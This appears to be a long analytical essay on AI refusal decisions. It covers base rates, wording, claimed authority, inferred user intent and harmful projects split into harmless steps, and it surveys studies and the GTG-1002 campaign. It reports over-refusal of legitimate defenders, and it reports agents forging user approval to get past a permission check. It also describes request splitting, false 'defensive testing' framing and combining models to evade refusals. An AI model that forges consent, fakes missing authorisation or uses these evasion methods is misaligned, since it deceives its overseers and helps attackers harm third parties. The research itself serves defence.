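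A model should also consider the whole group when choosing how to word a refusal. In the example, 96 of every 100 refused users had done nothing wrong, so an accusing refusal would insult nearly all of them. Askell and colleagues want Claude to decline such requests without judgment and to acknowledge that this particular user is probably not malicious.

A therapist would find it odd to treat a patient as one of 1,000 people who might have said the same sentence. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 mental health professionals and people who use language models for emotional support, then interviewed 16 of them. One professional understood why a model had refused to tell a user where to find methamphetamine, but in a clinic she would have asked, "what are you seeking from this?" The user might, for instance, have a landlord who had offered to accept the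 drug instead of rent. Another professional said that clinicians assess suicide risk in steps, asking about a plan, the means to carry it out and earlier attempts, and become more concerned with each yes. Users also wanted models to ask what they meant before refusing.

A single sentence is a poor summary of a person's purpose, and a few good questions can reveal a need that the request obscured. There is some evidence that models can learn to look past the wording. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) found that safety classifiers judged requests better when they were trained to describe the user's intent first. One training method did especially well on requests that looked harmful but weren't. The classifiers still struggled with dual-use requests, where they could describe the user's goal reasonably well but the right label remained in dispute.

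But asking works better in a clinic than in the codebase scan, because patients usually want help and get better help by telling the truth, whereas the intruder benefits from lying. A clinician can also watch a patient's reactions and follow up over weeks. In most of the cases that Tang and colleagues discuss, the user is the person at risk, but the intruder's victims are the company and its customers, who take no part in the conversation. The users in the study acknowledged that safeguards also have to deal with people who abuse the model.

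The two views conflict less than they seem to. Each answer a user gives becomes part of the input x, so the relevant group shrinks from everyone who might send the first message to everyone who might produce the whole conversation. The professionals are right to want that group to be as small as possible, but the model still has to choose one response for everyone left in it, as Askell and colleagues argue. Whether the group becomes safer as it shrinks depends on how hard it is for an attacker to give the same answers as a legitimate user. For example, anyone can type "this is my company's code," so that claim excludes almost nobody.

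The model also lacks the numbers it needs to choose a policy. It can imagine 1,000 senders, but it sees one conversation at a time and rarely learns what happened afterwards, so its sense of the base rate comes from training data in which people often only pretended to be attackers. The developer can estimate the base rate better because it can follow accounts over time, and it can then adjust the model's training or instructions for each kind of request. But even from a perfect estimate, the agent would learn only how many intruders to expect among the people asking for a scan, not whether a particular person is one.

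## How wording and claims of authority change refusals

A model has to respond even when it can't tell an owner from an intruder. It can comply with one request and refuse another for the same thing because of their wording or what the users say about themselves.

### Two requests for the same thing

In the earlier example of the pyrotechnic charge, o3 answered the version that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one, although both asked for the same information. OpenAI labels the blunter version malicious and the other dual-use, but neither mentions a target, a victim or a plan to hurt anyone. Someone preparing a fireworks display could have written either. The difference in wording is weak evidence about purpose, yet it determined whether o3 answered. OpenAI attributes this to refusal training, which taught models to judge the intent a prompt implies rather than what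 the answer would contain.

A single pair doesn't show how often this happens, but the difference between o3's two chains of thought makes chance an unlikely explanation.

Linder and colleagues found a similar split in three unnamed frontier models. They gave each model login details for a cloud storage account and asked it to find files whose names suggested passwords or keys, download them, and then erase a day of activity logs. All three models complied, but they all refused when an openly malicious introduction preceded the same request.

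The models were right to refuse when the user announced a malicious purpose, which is strong evidence of intent, but they should also have refused the same request without that statement. Security experts who rated the request's technical content, ignoring any stated purpose, judged that it would do a meaningful part of an attacker's work, had limited defensive value, and would rarely come from legitimate users. Few administrators need to collect passwords and then delete the record of it. The models apparently responded to the stated purpose and gave too little weight to the actions requested.

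An attacker has no reason to introduce a request by stating a harmful purpose. A model that relies on such introductions to decide what to refuse will mostly stop people who are careless or joking, so Linder and colleagues want refusals to depend on a request's technical content.

### Defenders who write like attackers

Models can refuse legitimate users because their work sounds like an attack. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender in a sanctioned event, so the researchers count every refusal as a mistake.

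Of the three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests it received, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Together they refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Campbell's (2026) blog post about the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, calls these outright refusals, but the paper's count also includes polite deflections and answers too vague to act on. All three models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current models refuse defenders.

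The rates varied enormously by task:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues explain this pattern by language, since a student can read logs without writing much that sounds like an attack. They listed 11 words that attackers often use, such as "exploit," "payload" and "bypass." The models refused 30.5% of the prompts containing at least one of these words and 11.2% of the others. The ratio of the two rates is the relative risk:

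30.5% / 11.2% ≈ 2.72

The paper describes the prompts without attack words as equivalent in meaning, but the two percentages come from different prompts in the competition. A student who writes "exploit" may well be asking for something riskier than a student who doesn't. The relative risk therefore combines the effects of the word and the task.

The method for counting refusals probably also exaggerates the effect. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list. Some were typical refusals, such as "I'm unable to," but others were warnings, such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for." A helpful answer about removing a potentially malicious file would therefore count as a refusal. These warnings presumably appear more often in answers about malware than in answers about logs, so the overcount would be largest for the tasks and words the study found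 most affected. When three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand, they counted 35% as refusals, while the program counted 50%. The researchers therefore treat their refusal rates as upper bounds.

The zero for log analysis also reflects how the researchers sorted the prompts. They assigned each prompt to the first category whose keywords it matched, and they checked log analysis last. A request to search the logs for signs of a breach would therefore count as incident response. Only prompts without any keyword from the other seven categories could count as log analysis, so this category was bound to look harmless.

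The 11 words also don't explain most of the refusals. Going by the published percentages, only about 120 prompts contained one of them, and the models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 or so refusals were of prompts with none of the words. Consistent with this, Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse, and measured how often each classifier rated a refused prompt as more likely to be refused than an answered one. A classifier given only whether a prompt contained attack words or mentioned authorisation did so 57% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier given embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's overall meaning, did so 83% of the time.

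Refused prompts were also similar to each other. On average, the models had refused 32.7% of the ten prompts closest in meaning to a refused prompt, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered one. The paper concludes that models react to a general resemblance to harmful requests rather than to a list of forbidden words. Campbell's blog post blames the words themselves more, but the classifier results don't support that. Adding harmless questions with the word "exploit" to the training data would not be enough to fix the problem, because defenders have to discuss the same techniques as attackers, whatever words they use.

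### What happened when students mentioned their authority

Campbell and colleagues found that models refused more often when students explained that they were defenders, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The models refused 21.8% of the prompts that contained a sign of authorisation, such as "blue team" (the usual name for the defending side) or the name of the competition, and 11.6% of the rest. They refused 50% of the prompts that contained both an attack word and a sign of authorisation, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

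Students may mention their authority mainly when they ask for something that sounds bad. In that case the task, rather than the mention, would explain the higher refusal rate. To test this, the researchers had the prompts rewritten without the signs of authorisation, keeping the technical content and any attack words, and gave the new versions to the models. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In the paper's example, Llama refused a request for a password-testing tool that mentioned training for a competition, then fully answered a version that called it a challenge.

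The experiment is a sensible idea, but it has a gap. The paper says that the researchers rewrote the refused prompts. If they left the answered prompts alone, the refusal rate could only stay the same or fall, because no answered prompt had a chance of becoming a refusal. Some refused prompts would also get an answer on a second attempt even without any rewriting. The fall from 21.8% to 13.7% means that the models refused about 63% of these prompts again:

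13.7% / 21.8% ≈ 63%

If the models would have refused 63% of the unchanged prompts on a second run, the rewriting had no effect. Campbell and colleagues don't report such a run, which would have easily settled the question. Also, only about 130 prompts contained a sign of authorisation, so the fall amounts to roughly ten refusals.

The list of signs was also rather broad. It included "our network," "our system" and "competition," which a student might write without claiming permission for anything. Besides changing the claim, the rewriting removed the example's references to a try-out and to the people being trained, and either removal might have affected the answer.

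The study therefore shows that mentioning authority didn't protect these students from refusals. It is plausible, but still uncertain, that mentioning authority made refusals more likely.

### Whether such suspicion is a mistake

Campbell and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the effect, if it is real. A justification may signal to the model that the request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that people trying to get around its safeguards often pretend to be authorised. The researchers consider both to be failures, because in real security work authorisation is explicit and other people can check it.

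But a model can't check a claim of authority in a prompt. By Bayes' rule, such a claim should raise suspicion only if attackers make it more often than legitimate users do. About 5 or 6% of the defenders' prompts in Campbell and colleagues' data had a sign of authorisation, but the data set has no attackers, so it can't show what share of them write such things. If 20% do, the models were right to become more suspicious, but if only 1% do, they should have become less suspicious.

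However, distrust of claimed authority should lead to a refusal mainly when a request is already close to the agent's threshold for refusing. In the earlier example, one request in 1,000 is malicious and the agent should refuse above a 2% chance of malice. If 20% of attackers and 5.5% of legitimate users claim authority, the claim raises the chance of malice from 0.1% to about 0.4%. Even if every attacker made the claim, the chance would reach only 1.8%, so the agent should still help. For a kind of request where one in 100 is malicious, the original rates would raise the chance from 1% to 3.5%, and the agent should refuse.

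Training may also have given the models a distorted idea of who makes such claims. Falsely claiming permission is an obvious tactic for paid attackers. If false claims are common in the training data and honest ones are rare, a model will learn to distrust such claims more than it should in real use. That distrust would have been clearly mistaken for the students in the competition, who mentioned the event because they were taking part in it.

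### Models that accept the claim

A model can also be too trusting. In the alignment section of the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic reports a measure called "accepting unverifiable authorization." It covers cases where a model treats an unverifiable claim of authority or permission as verified and then does something it would otherwise decline. Mythos 5.1 did this about as readily as Mythos 5 but somewhat more readily than Opus 5, an increase Anthropic calls worrying.

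The measure comes from the automated audit, in which one model plays the user and invents the circumstances, including the system prompt and, in some sessions, the results of tool calls. Anthropic ran about 4,100 of these investigations for each model, based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions. A judge model scored every transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour, on a scale up to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores.

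The average is useful for comparing models but hard to interpret on its own. The judge scores every transcript for accepting false authority, even if nobody in it claims any, so the average depends heavily on which scenarios Anthropic included. A difference in the average could mean that Mythos 5.1 accepted more false claims, or that it did worse things after accepting them. A developer can't use the average to work out how many false claims out of 100 would succeed against the model.

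In the same audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 over-refuses about as much as other recent models. Its greater trust in claims apparently didn't help legitimate users much more, at least in these scenarios. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the model treats a true claim as false, the error the students may have encountered.

Anthropic also found agents inventing authority. In one internal case, a user told Fable 5.1 to "post" a review of some code. A subagent (a second agent that the first one starts for part of a job) declined because a message from another agent isn't the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent with a message that claimed to come from the user by name, said that the user had written the review, and asked it not to check again. A permission check outside the model blocked the command. In another case, Fable 5.1 got past a rule requiring the user's approval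 for a deletion by quoting an approval that the user had never written. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Still, when an agent receives a claim of authority from another program, that program may have made it up to get the job done.

*SudoBench* (2026) measures both errors, refusing authorised requests and carrying out unauthorised ones, with pairs of requests in which only one is authorised. When models were given no information about authorisation, the two requests in a pair were identical to them, and they refused only 40% of the unauthorised requests.

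With the information added, refusals of unauthorised requests rose sharply. GPT-5.4 and three Chinese models, Kimi K2.6, MiMo v2.5 Pro and GLM 5.1, refused 98% to 100% of them but completed only 33% to 61% of the authorised requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 31.9% of the authorised requests without the information and 60.0% with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model that both refused more than 90% of the unauthorised requests and completed more than 70% of the authorised ones.

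In 22% of these failures, the model said it refused because the data sounded sensitive (for instance, it came from a human resources department) and cited nothing about who had permission to use it. In another 12%, the model claimed that some authorisation was missing, though the system had not said so. When models received the fullest information, the first kind of refusal became less common, but false claims of missing authorisation became more common because the models misread the list of what they were allowed to do.

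So a sensitive subject can lead a model to refuse even when it has been told that the request is authorized. This makes the students' experience less surprising, because models often fail to act on a permission supplied by the system, and a claim to be on the blue team is much weaker evidence than that.

### The model's picture of the user

A model might react to wording without forming any view of the user. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a view inside three small open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

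The researchers first had each model read a conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as education, emotional state and whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. They treated the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers as its beliefs. The aim was to find out what the model infers about the user, even if it is wrong.

The researchers then compressed the model's activations for the conversation into a list of 128 numbers, the user vector. They inserted this vector into a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation, and asked the copy the same questions. Training adjusted how the vector was made and inserted, to keep this loss small:

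loss = KL( b ‖ b̂ )

Here b is the set of probabilities from the model that read the conversation, b̂ is the set from the copy, and KL is the same measure of difference used in the reinforcement learning formula. The vector is the copy's only information about the conversation, so the copy can match the first model's answers only if the vector contains what that model inferred about the user.

For Llama, the position of the user vector between adversarial and benign intent predicted refusals well. Across 390 questions that models are supposed to refuse, a classifier using only this position ranked a refused question above an answered one 94% of the time.

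Holmov and colleagues tested whether the inferred intent also affects refusals by altering it inside Llama while leaving the harmful requests unchanged. Shifting the inferred intent from adversarial towards benign reduced refusals from 98% to 62%. This required full access to the model's internals, which chat users don't have.

Part of that fall was unrelated to intent. Changes of the same size in random directions reduced refusals to 87% on average, and so did changing the user's inferred gender. Disturbing the model in almost any way therefore lowered refusals by about 11 percentage points. The other 25 points are the better estimate of the effect of changing the inferred intent. Even after that change, the model still refused most of the requests it had refused before, so the request itself still mattered a great deal.

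The researchers may have changed more than intent. Benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of its errors, and a conversational rather than hostile tone lay along nearly the same direction in the models, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 between them. Moving towards benign intent therefore also meant moving towards a friendlier and more trusting user, and the experiment doesn't show which of these reduced the refusals.

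A harder problem is that people who ask for harmful things usually also seem to mean harm. About half of the training conversations were ordinary chats and the other half were prompts written to get around safeguards, so the benign and adversarial users in this data also differ in how harmful their requests are. The change might have made Llama treat the request as less harmful rather than the user as better intentioned. Comparing Llama's responses to the same request from users whose earlier messages gave different impressions of their intent would help separate these two explanations.

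The refusal experiments also used only the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and changed its activations at a single layer. The result is good evidence that something like a picture of the user can influence refusals in one small model, but it is not enough to assume that Fable or GPT-6.2 has the same mechanism.

In the same study, researchers added statements such as "I don't have much money" to ordinary requests and trained simple classifiers to recognise the stated attribute from the model's activations. For Llama, these classifiers scored 0.99 out of 1 on other requests with such statements, but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where the model had to infer the attribute and chance would give about 0.34. The model seems to represent what users say about themselves differently from what it infers from the way they talk. This may be one reason why a student's statement about being a defender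 didn't make the model treat the request like a defender's, although nobody has tested that directly.

Commercial models also respond differently depending on who the user seems to be. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 borderline requests under 280 identities, a quarter of them well-known people in AI. They ran the model in Claude Code, which normally shows the model the email address of the user's account. On average, Sonnet 5 refused the well-known AI figures about as often as ordinary users, but it treated some of them differently. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model was suspicious 7.3 percentage points less often than with an average user and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. When the user appeared to be Emily Bender, a linguist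 known for criticising claims about language models, it was suspicious 14 points more often and gave substantive help 13 points less often.

These are among the most extreme results out of 280 identities, and picking the extremes tends to exaggerate an effect. Askell's advantage in suspicion also varied from 3.3 to 11 points depending on which email address the researchers used. A repeat with GLM-5.2 showed no significant differences in suspicion between individuals. So the effect on borderline requests may be specific to some models, and it is small for nearly everyone. Still, the researchers produced it by typing in a name and an email address, without changing the requests.

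Sonnet's reasoning gave little sign of this. Across the main experiments with Claude, which were not limited to borderline requests, a judge model found that the reasoning explicitly mentioned recognising the user in 0.84% of trials, though it could read only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning. When Zhong and colleagues instead told the models that the user worked in AI alignment, without naming anyone, the models' behaviour also changed, but their reasoning mentioned the user or a possible test much more often. Switching the reasoning off weakened the effect of this statement far more than the effect of a recognised name. A developer who reads the reasoning may therefore notice when a claim about expertise affects a model's behaviour, but will usually miss the effect of a name.

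## Harm spread over many harmless-looking steps

A harmful project can consist of requests that a model has no good reason to refuse. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) recounts a real case in which people used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do, and none of those requests had to mention the false identity.

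The intruder with the stolen codebase could work the same way. After the scan, he might ask for a test that confirms one of the flaws, a script that copies a database table to a file, and a script that uploads files to a server. Programmers ask for each of these every day to check repairs, export data and store backups. Together, the test and scripts could help him steal customer records. Request splitting means dividing a harmful project into smaller requests that each look harmless.

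### What a judgment of single requests has to miss

Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 users are attackers. Ten of them make all four requests, and the other 90 make none. Among legitimate users, 10% make each request, and someone who makes one is no more likely than anyone else to make another. (The numbers are invented.)

| What the agent knows | Attackers | Legitimate users | Chance of malice |
|---|---|---|---|
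| The user made one particular request of the four | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| The same user made all four | 10 | about 10 | about 50% |

Each request is equally common in both groups, so seeing just one leaves the chance of malice at the base rate of 0.1%, but seeing the full set raises it to about 50%.

A rule that judges each request alone can either accept all four, which helps all ten attackers, or refuse at least one, which breaks the sequence but also turns away 9,990 legitimate users. If helping an attacker does fifty times as much harm as refusing a legitimate user, as in the earlier example, that refusal prevents 500 units of harm but loses 9,990 units of benefit. As with the codebase scan, better training can't supply the missing information.

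Real requests are not independent, though. A penetration tester might make all four in an ordinary week. If 1% of legitimate users do, then 999 legitimate users and the ten attackers make all four requests, and the chance that any one of these users is malicious is only 1%. That is below the 2% threshold for refusing, so the agent should still help. Seeing the whole sequence is useful only if few legitimate users make the same requests.

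An agent can fail to consider a sequence of steps as a whole for several reasons. The user may have split the steps across sessions or accounts, so the agent never sees them all. The agent may see every step in one long task but not work out what they add up to. Or the request may have been plainly harmful at the start, but the agent has lost track of it among the tool results that followed.

### Permitted pieces of a forbidden whole

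Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give a general argument about projects split across sessions. They write a forbidden output w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each e is a smaller piece and S is the structure that puts the pieces together. A safeguard that checks one output at a time can make sure that every piece is permitted. It can't make sure of anything about w if the user requests the pieces in separate conversations and assembles them elsewhere. Some way of splitting w always exists, since any text breaks down into words and letters, and a useful model has to be allowed to produce those. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the novelist Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his laws of robotics, where several robots each do something innocent and together poison a person.

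This argument is limited, because someone who wants to assemble a forbidden text out of single letters must already know the text, so the model contributes nothing. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker needs to know both the structure and which pieces to ask for, and they say that the practical risk has to be assessed case by case. They also note two ways around this limit that matter for agents. The user may be able to get the structure from the model itself, and a tool that receives several permitted outputs may combine them without the user's help.

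So it matters a lot which part of the work a refusal leaves to the attacker. Refusing to turn a flaw into a working attack may stop an intruder even if he can get a list of flaws and an upload script. This is a good argument for blocking exploit development while allowing searches for vulnerabilities, as Anthropic's safeguards for Sonnet 5 do.

Refusal helps much less when the hard part of a project is harmless and the harmful part is easy. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this with 300 tasks that called for a working program with a deliberate security hole. They used a capable model for the difficult, harmless part and a weaker one, which rarely refuses, for the rest. Working alone, Llama 2 70B succeeded in at most about 3% of the tasks, and Claude 3 Opus succeeded in none because it refused. Together they succeeded in 43%.

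Opus also scored zero when Jones and colleagues gave it both parts separately, so it evidently refused the harmful part. The refusal made no difference because the attacker never needed Opus for that part. The size of the gain depended on the weaker model. Mistral 7B completed 24% of the tasks alone and 50% with Opus. GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the hole, which is less reliable than a check by security experts. But judging errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

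Brown and colleagues measured the same kind of gain on newer models. They define misuse uplift as

uplift = success rate with the strong model − success rate with a weak model alone

which corresponds to the difference in the earlier formula for H, the harm that a refusal prevents. To find questions where the strong model would matter, they generated 4,800 candidates in biology and kept 50 that safety-trained models refused, weak models got wrong and several willing strong models agreed on.

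GPT-5 answered about 1% of these questions when asked them directly. It answered 48% of the smaller questions derived from them, and a weak model used those answers to get 45% of the original questions right. An improved way of splitting the questions raised this to 51%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 3% to between 42% and 46%.

These jumps overstate the uplift. The questions were multiple choice, and the weak model alone did about as well as guessing, so the results should be compared with guessing rather than with a model that refuses to answer. GPT-5 also left about half of the smaller questions unanswered, which suggests that many of them still looked suspicious. On questions that a strong model was willing to answer, splitting gave worse results than asking directly, so a refusal can reduce the quality of the help an attacker gets even if the attacker finds a way around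 it.

The pieces are hard to recognise one by one. Brown and colleagues gave Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text, pieces of questions that models refuse and pieces of questions that they answer freely. It ranked a piece of a refused question as more harmful than a piece of an answered one 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training it on such examples raised the figure to 76%. For prompts that try to get the whole forbidden answer at once, the same training raised it from 71% to 89%. Checking one user's requests together can do better, if the developer can link them to the same person.

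### GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a real operation of this kind in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company detected it in mid-September and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

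The operators split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate on their own and presented them to Claude as defensive security testing. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, or deciding which data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Claude sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

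Linder and colleagues use the case to show the limits of their own framework, which judges each prompt separately. They call such judgments "necessary but not sufficient", because requests that each contribute little can together supply the decisive parts of an attack.

That is true, but Anthropic's account suggests that splitting was only part of the problem. Claude's tasks included creating a hidden account for later access and sorting stolen data by its value to intelligence services. A security test might include the hidden account, but sorting data for spies is hard to explain as defence. Anthropic says that Claude worked on the pieces without the broader malicious context, but also that it kept track of operations over several days and documented the complete progress of the attack. At least some of the Claude instances must have seen much of the attack. The false claim to be testing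 defences was probably as important as the splitting, and a model that examined its tasks more closely might have refused some of the later steps.

According to Anthropic, it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, which no person could do by hand. Volume and duration are visible in an account's activity but not in any single prompt. A slower attack on fewer targets might have gone unnoticed for longer. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations. It also improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

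Security specialists complained that outsiders couldn't check much of this. CyberScoop quotes the British researcher Kevin Beaumont, who objected that the report had no indicators of compromise. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that these are the hard evidence that lets other defenders look for the same attack. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* made the same complaint and accused Anthropic of showing off its product. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* questioned whether the attack was really so autonomous. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack methods, has since added the campaign to its public database, but the entry follows Anthropic's version closely and adds little independent support.

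Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Anthropic agrees that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, but considers this a reason for concern because it means the group's advantage came from coordinating ordinary tools on a large scale.

Anthropic says that the operators had to convince Claude to take part, but it doesn't say how many requests Claude refused, at which steps, or how often a refused request succeeded later. This is the most important omission for understanding refusal, because without those details nobody outside the company can tell whether the model's training slowed the group down considerably or hardly at all.

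### One long task

If the intruder makes his four requests in a single session, the agent has all of them in front of it but may still fail to work out what they add up to. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in coding agents in *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*. They generated about 2,200 cybersecurity requests that would produce something harmful but never state a harmful purpose. Such a request might list a series of legitimate operations without mentioning their joint effect. Several language models checked that each request had a harmful capability behind it.

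Xu and colleagues ran nine agents on these requests in OpenHands, an open-source system for running coding agents. The agents' safety varied widely across areas of cybersecurity, so testing an agent in only one area, such as malware, could be misleading. A guardrail that checked each step caught significantly more harmful cases than the agents refused at the initial prompt, but it still missed a substantial share.

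Checking single steps helps even when the harm lies in their combination, probably because an agent's later steps reveal more than the prompt does. A prompt can leave the consequence unstated, but the agent eventually has to write code that does a particular thing to a particular file, and a check at that point can take the earlier steps into account.

Xu and colleagues also tried a dry run, in which the model imagines its actions and their plausible consequences without executing anything. This recovered a meaningful part of the guardrail's advantage. The dry run gives the model no new facts, so some of the failures must have come from not thinking ahead. That is encouraging, because developers can do something about this, while they often can't supply missing information.

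A dry run of the intruder's four requests would show customer records leaving a database for an outside server, and the agent would have good reason to ask about that before going on. But a dry run would show the same thing for a company moving its backups, and the judges who labelled the requests in this study could not know who might send them.

A long task can also make a refusal look like a failure to finish the work. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026) reports that coding assistants that refused harmful prompts when asked directly could produce the same material during an ongoing programming job. The agent has seen the harmful content, but it treats that content as material to process and judges the job instead.

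### Requests buried under tool results

The evidence on buried requests comes mainly from the image experiment by Takehi and colleagues, which found that models refuse less often when they have tools. In one example, Qwen3-VL refused to help disable a door lock without tools, but explained how to do it after five tool calls. Takehi and colleagues suspect the cause is what they call context dilution, in which each tool result adds more text or images between the harmful request at the beginning and the final answer.

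To test this, they selected the requests that a model had refused without tools, which showed it could recognise the harm. They then measured how often the same model failed to refuse when tools were available. The failure rate was close to zero when the model called no tools and rose steadily with one, two, and three or more calls.

This pattern fits dilution, but the number of tool calls could also be a result of the decision to comply rather than its cause, because the models chose how many calls to make. A model that is going to refuse has little reason to inspect the image first, while one that has already started to help will keep going.

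A second experiment avoids this problem because the researchers made the change themselves. They repeated the original request and image after the last tool result, just before the final answer. Every model they tested then refused more often, and the failure rate fell by 7.6% on average. Takehi and colleagues describe the remedy as partial, which suggests that this is a relative reduction. Averaged over the 11 models, tools had raised the failure rate from 32.3% to 38.0%. A relative reduction of 7.6% would lower it to about 35.1%, undoing roughly half of the increase.

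The other half needs a different explanation, such as the models' tendency to describe what the tools found before considering whether to answer. Even the half that disappeared might not all be due to dilution. Reading a harmful request twice could make a model more careful even when nothing separates the two copies. Repeating the request to models without tools would have shown how much of the effect comes from repetition alone.

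The position of the extra material may matter more than its length. Kumar and colleagues tested a long Wikipedia page placed before the request, so the model still read the request last, and the page had little effect on most models. In an agent's trajectory, tool results come after the request, and restating the request makes it the most recent item again.

Restating the request takes little effort, and a developer can automate it without knowing whether the request is harmful. But it can only remind a model of harm that the request itself reveals. An agent scanning the codebase would reread a sentence that was ambiguous the first time. If the intruder has split his project across sessions, none of them contains a harmful request to repeat.

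## Judging what the help enables instead of what the user intends

A model that can't find out why a user wants something can still judge what its help would make possible. OpenAI used this idea to train GPT-5 to give what it calls safe completions, the most helpful answers that stay within a safety policy. The owner and the intruder still get the same response to the same request, but the model can now give partial help instead of having to choose between full help and refusal.

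### How OpenAI trains for safe completions

The method keeps the two stages of deliberative alignment but changes both. In the first stage, the examples previously showed a model deciding whether to comply or refuse. OpenAI replaced that choice with three response modes. If the request is harmless, the model answers directly. If the policy restricts the content without forbidding it, the model gives general guidance that nobody could follow as instructions. If the model can't safely fulfil any part of the request, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

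During reinforcement learning, one score measures how helpful the response is (h) and another how safe it is (s). Both lie between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

The safety score is 1 for a response that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score is high if the response does what the user asked. It can also be high if the response helps in another way, such as by explaining a refusal well and offering a useful alternative.

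Suppose a user pastes the code of a login page into a chat and asks for a working attack on it. Three possible answers, with invented scores, would earn the following rewards:

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working attack with instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A general explanation of the flaw, with corrected code | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

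Training therefore pushes the model towards the explanation. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, a flat refusal was an easy way to score well on harmlessness, but here it gets almost no reward. Because the scores are multiplied, helpfulness also can't make up for a safety score of zero. OpenAI's earlier method added rule-based rewards to the helpfulness score, so the weights on those rewards had to be large enough to stop helpfulness from making up for an unsafe response.

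The result depends on how the policy treats borderline answers. The working attack would score higher than the explanation if its safety score were above 0.6. If the best safe answer were worth only 0.3 to the user, the attack would need a safety score above only 0.3. The formula therefore allows more serious violations on subjects where the safe alternatives are less useful.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old version, the model refused any prompt that asked for "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or closely resembled such a request. Under the new one, the test is whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, which OpenAI calls meaningful facilitation. For example, a user who asks which strategies car thieves find most effective can get a broad overview of commonly known methods. This standard is close to H, the harm that a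 refusal prevents in the earlier threshold calculation, because both depend on what the model's help adds.

Intent still matters when the user states it. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should politely refuse to give even general information that the policy otherwise allows.

GPT-5 withheld the technical values when given the pyrotechnics question in the wording that o3 had answered in full. It referred the user to professional standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a template for the calculation with symbols in place of numbers. OpenAI's example doesn't include GPT-5's reply to the blunter wording, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 treats the two wordings alike.

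### What the experiments found

OpenAI tested the method on two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same architecture, amount of safety training and non-safety training data, but one learned to refuse and the other learned to give safe completions. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides their safety training.

The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, more than half of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model graded each answer as safe or unsafe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

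| Apparent intent of the prompt | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points higher |

The scoring scale explains much of the large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts. A bare refusal scores 1, information about safety scores 2, and a concrete alternative can score 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two without giving malicious users anything they wanted.

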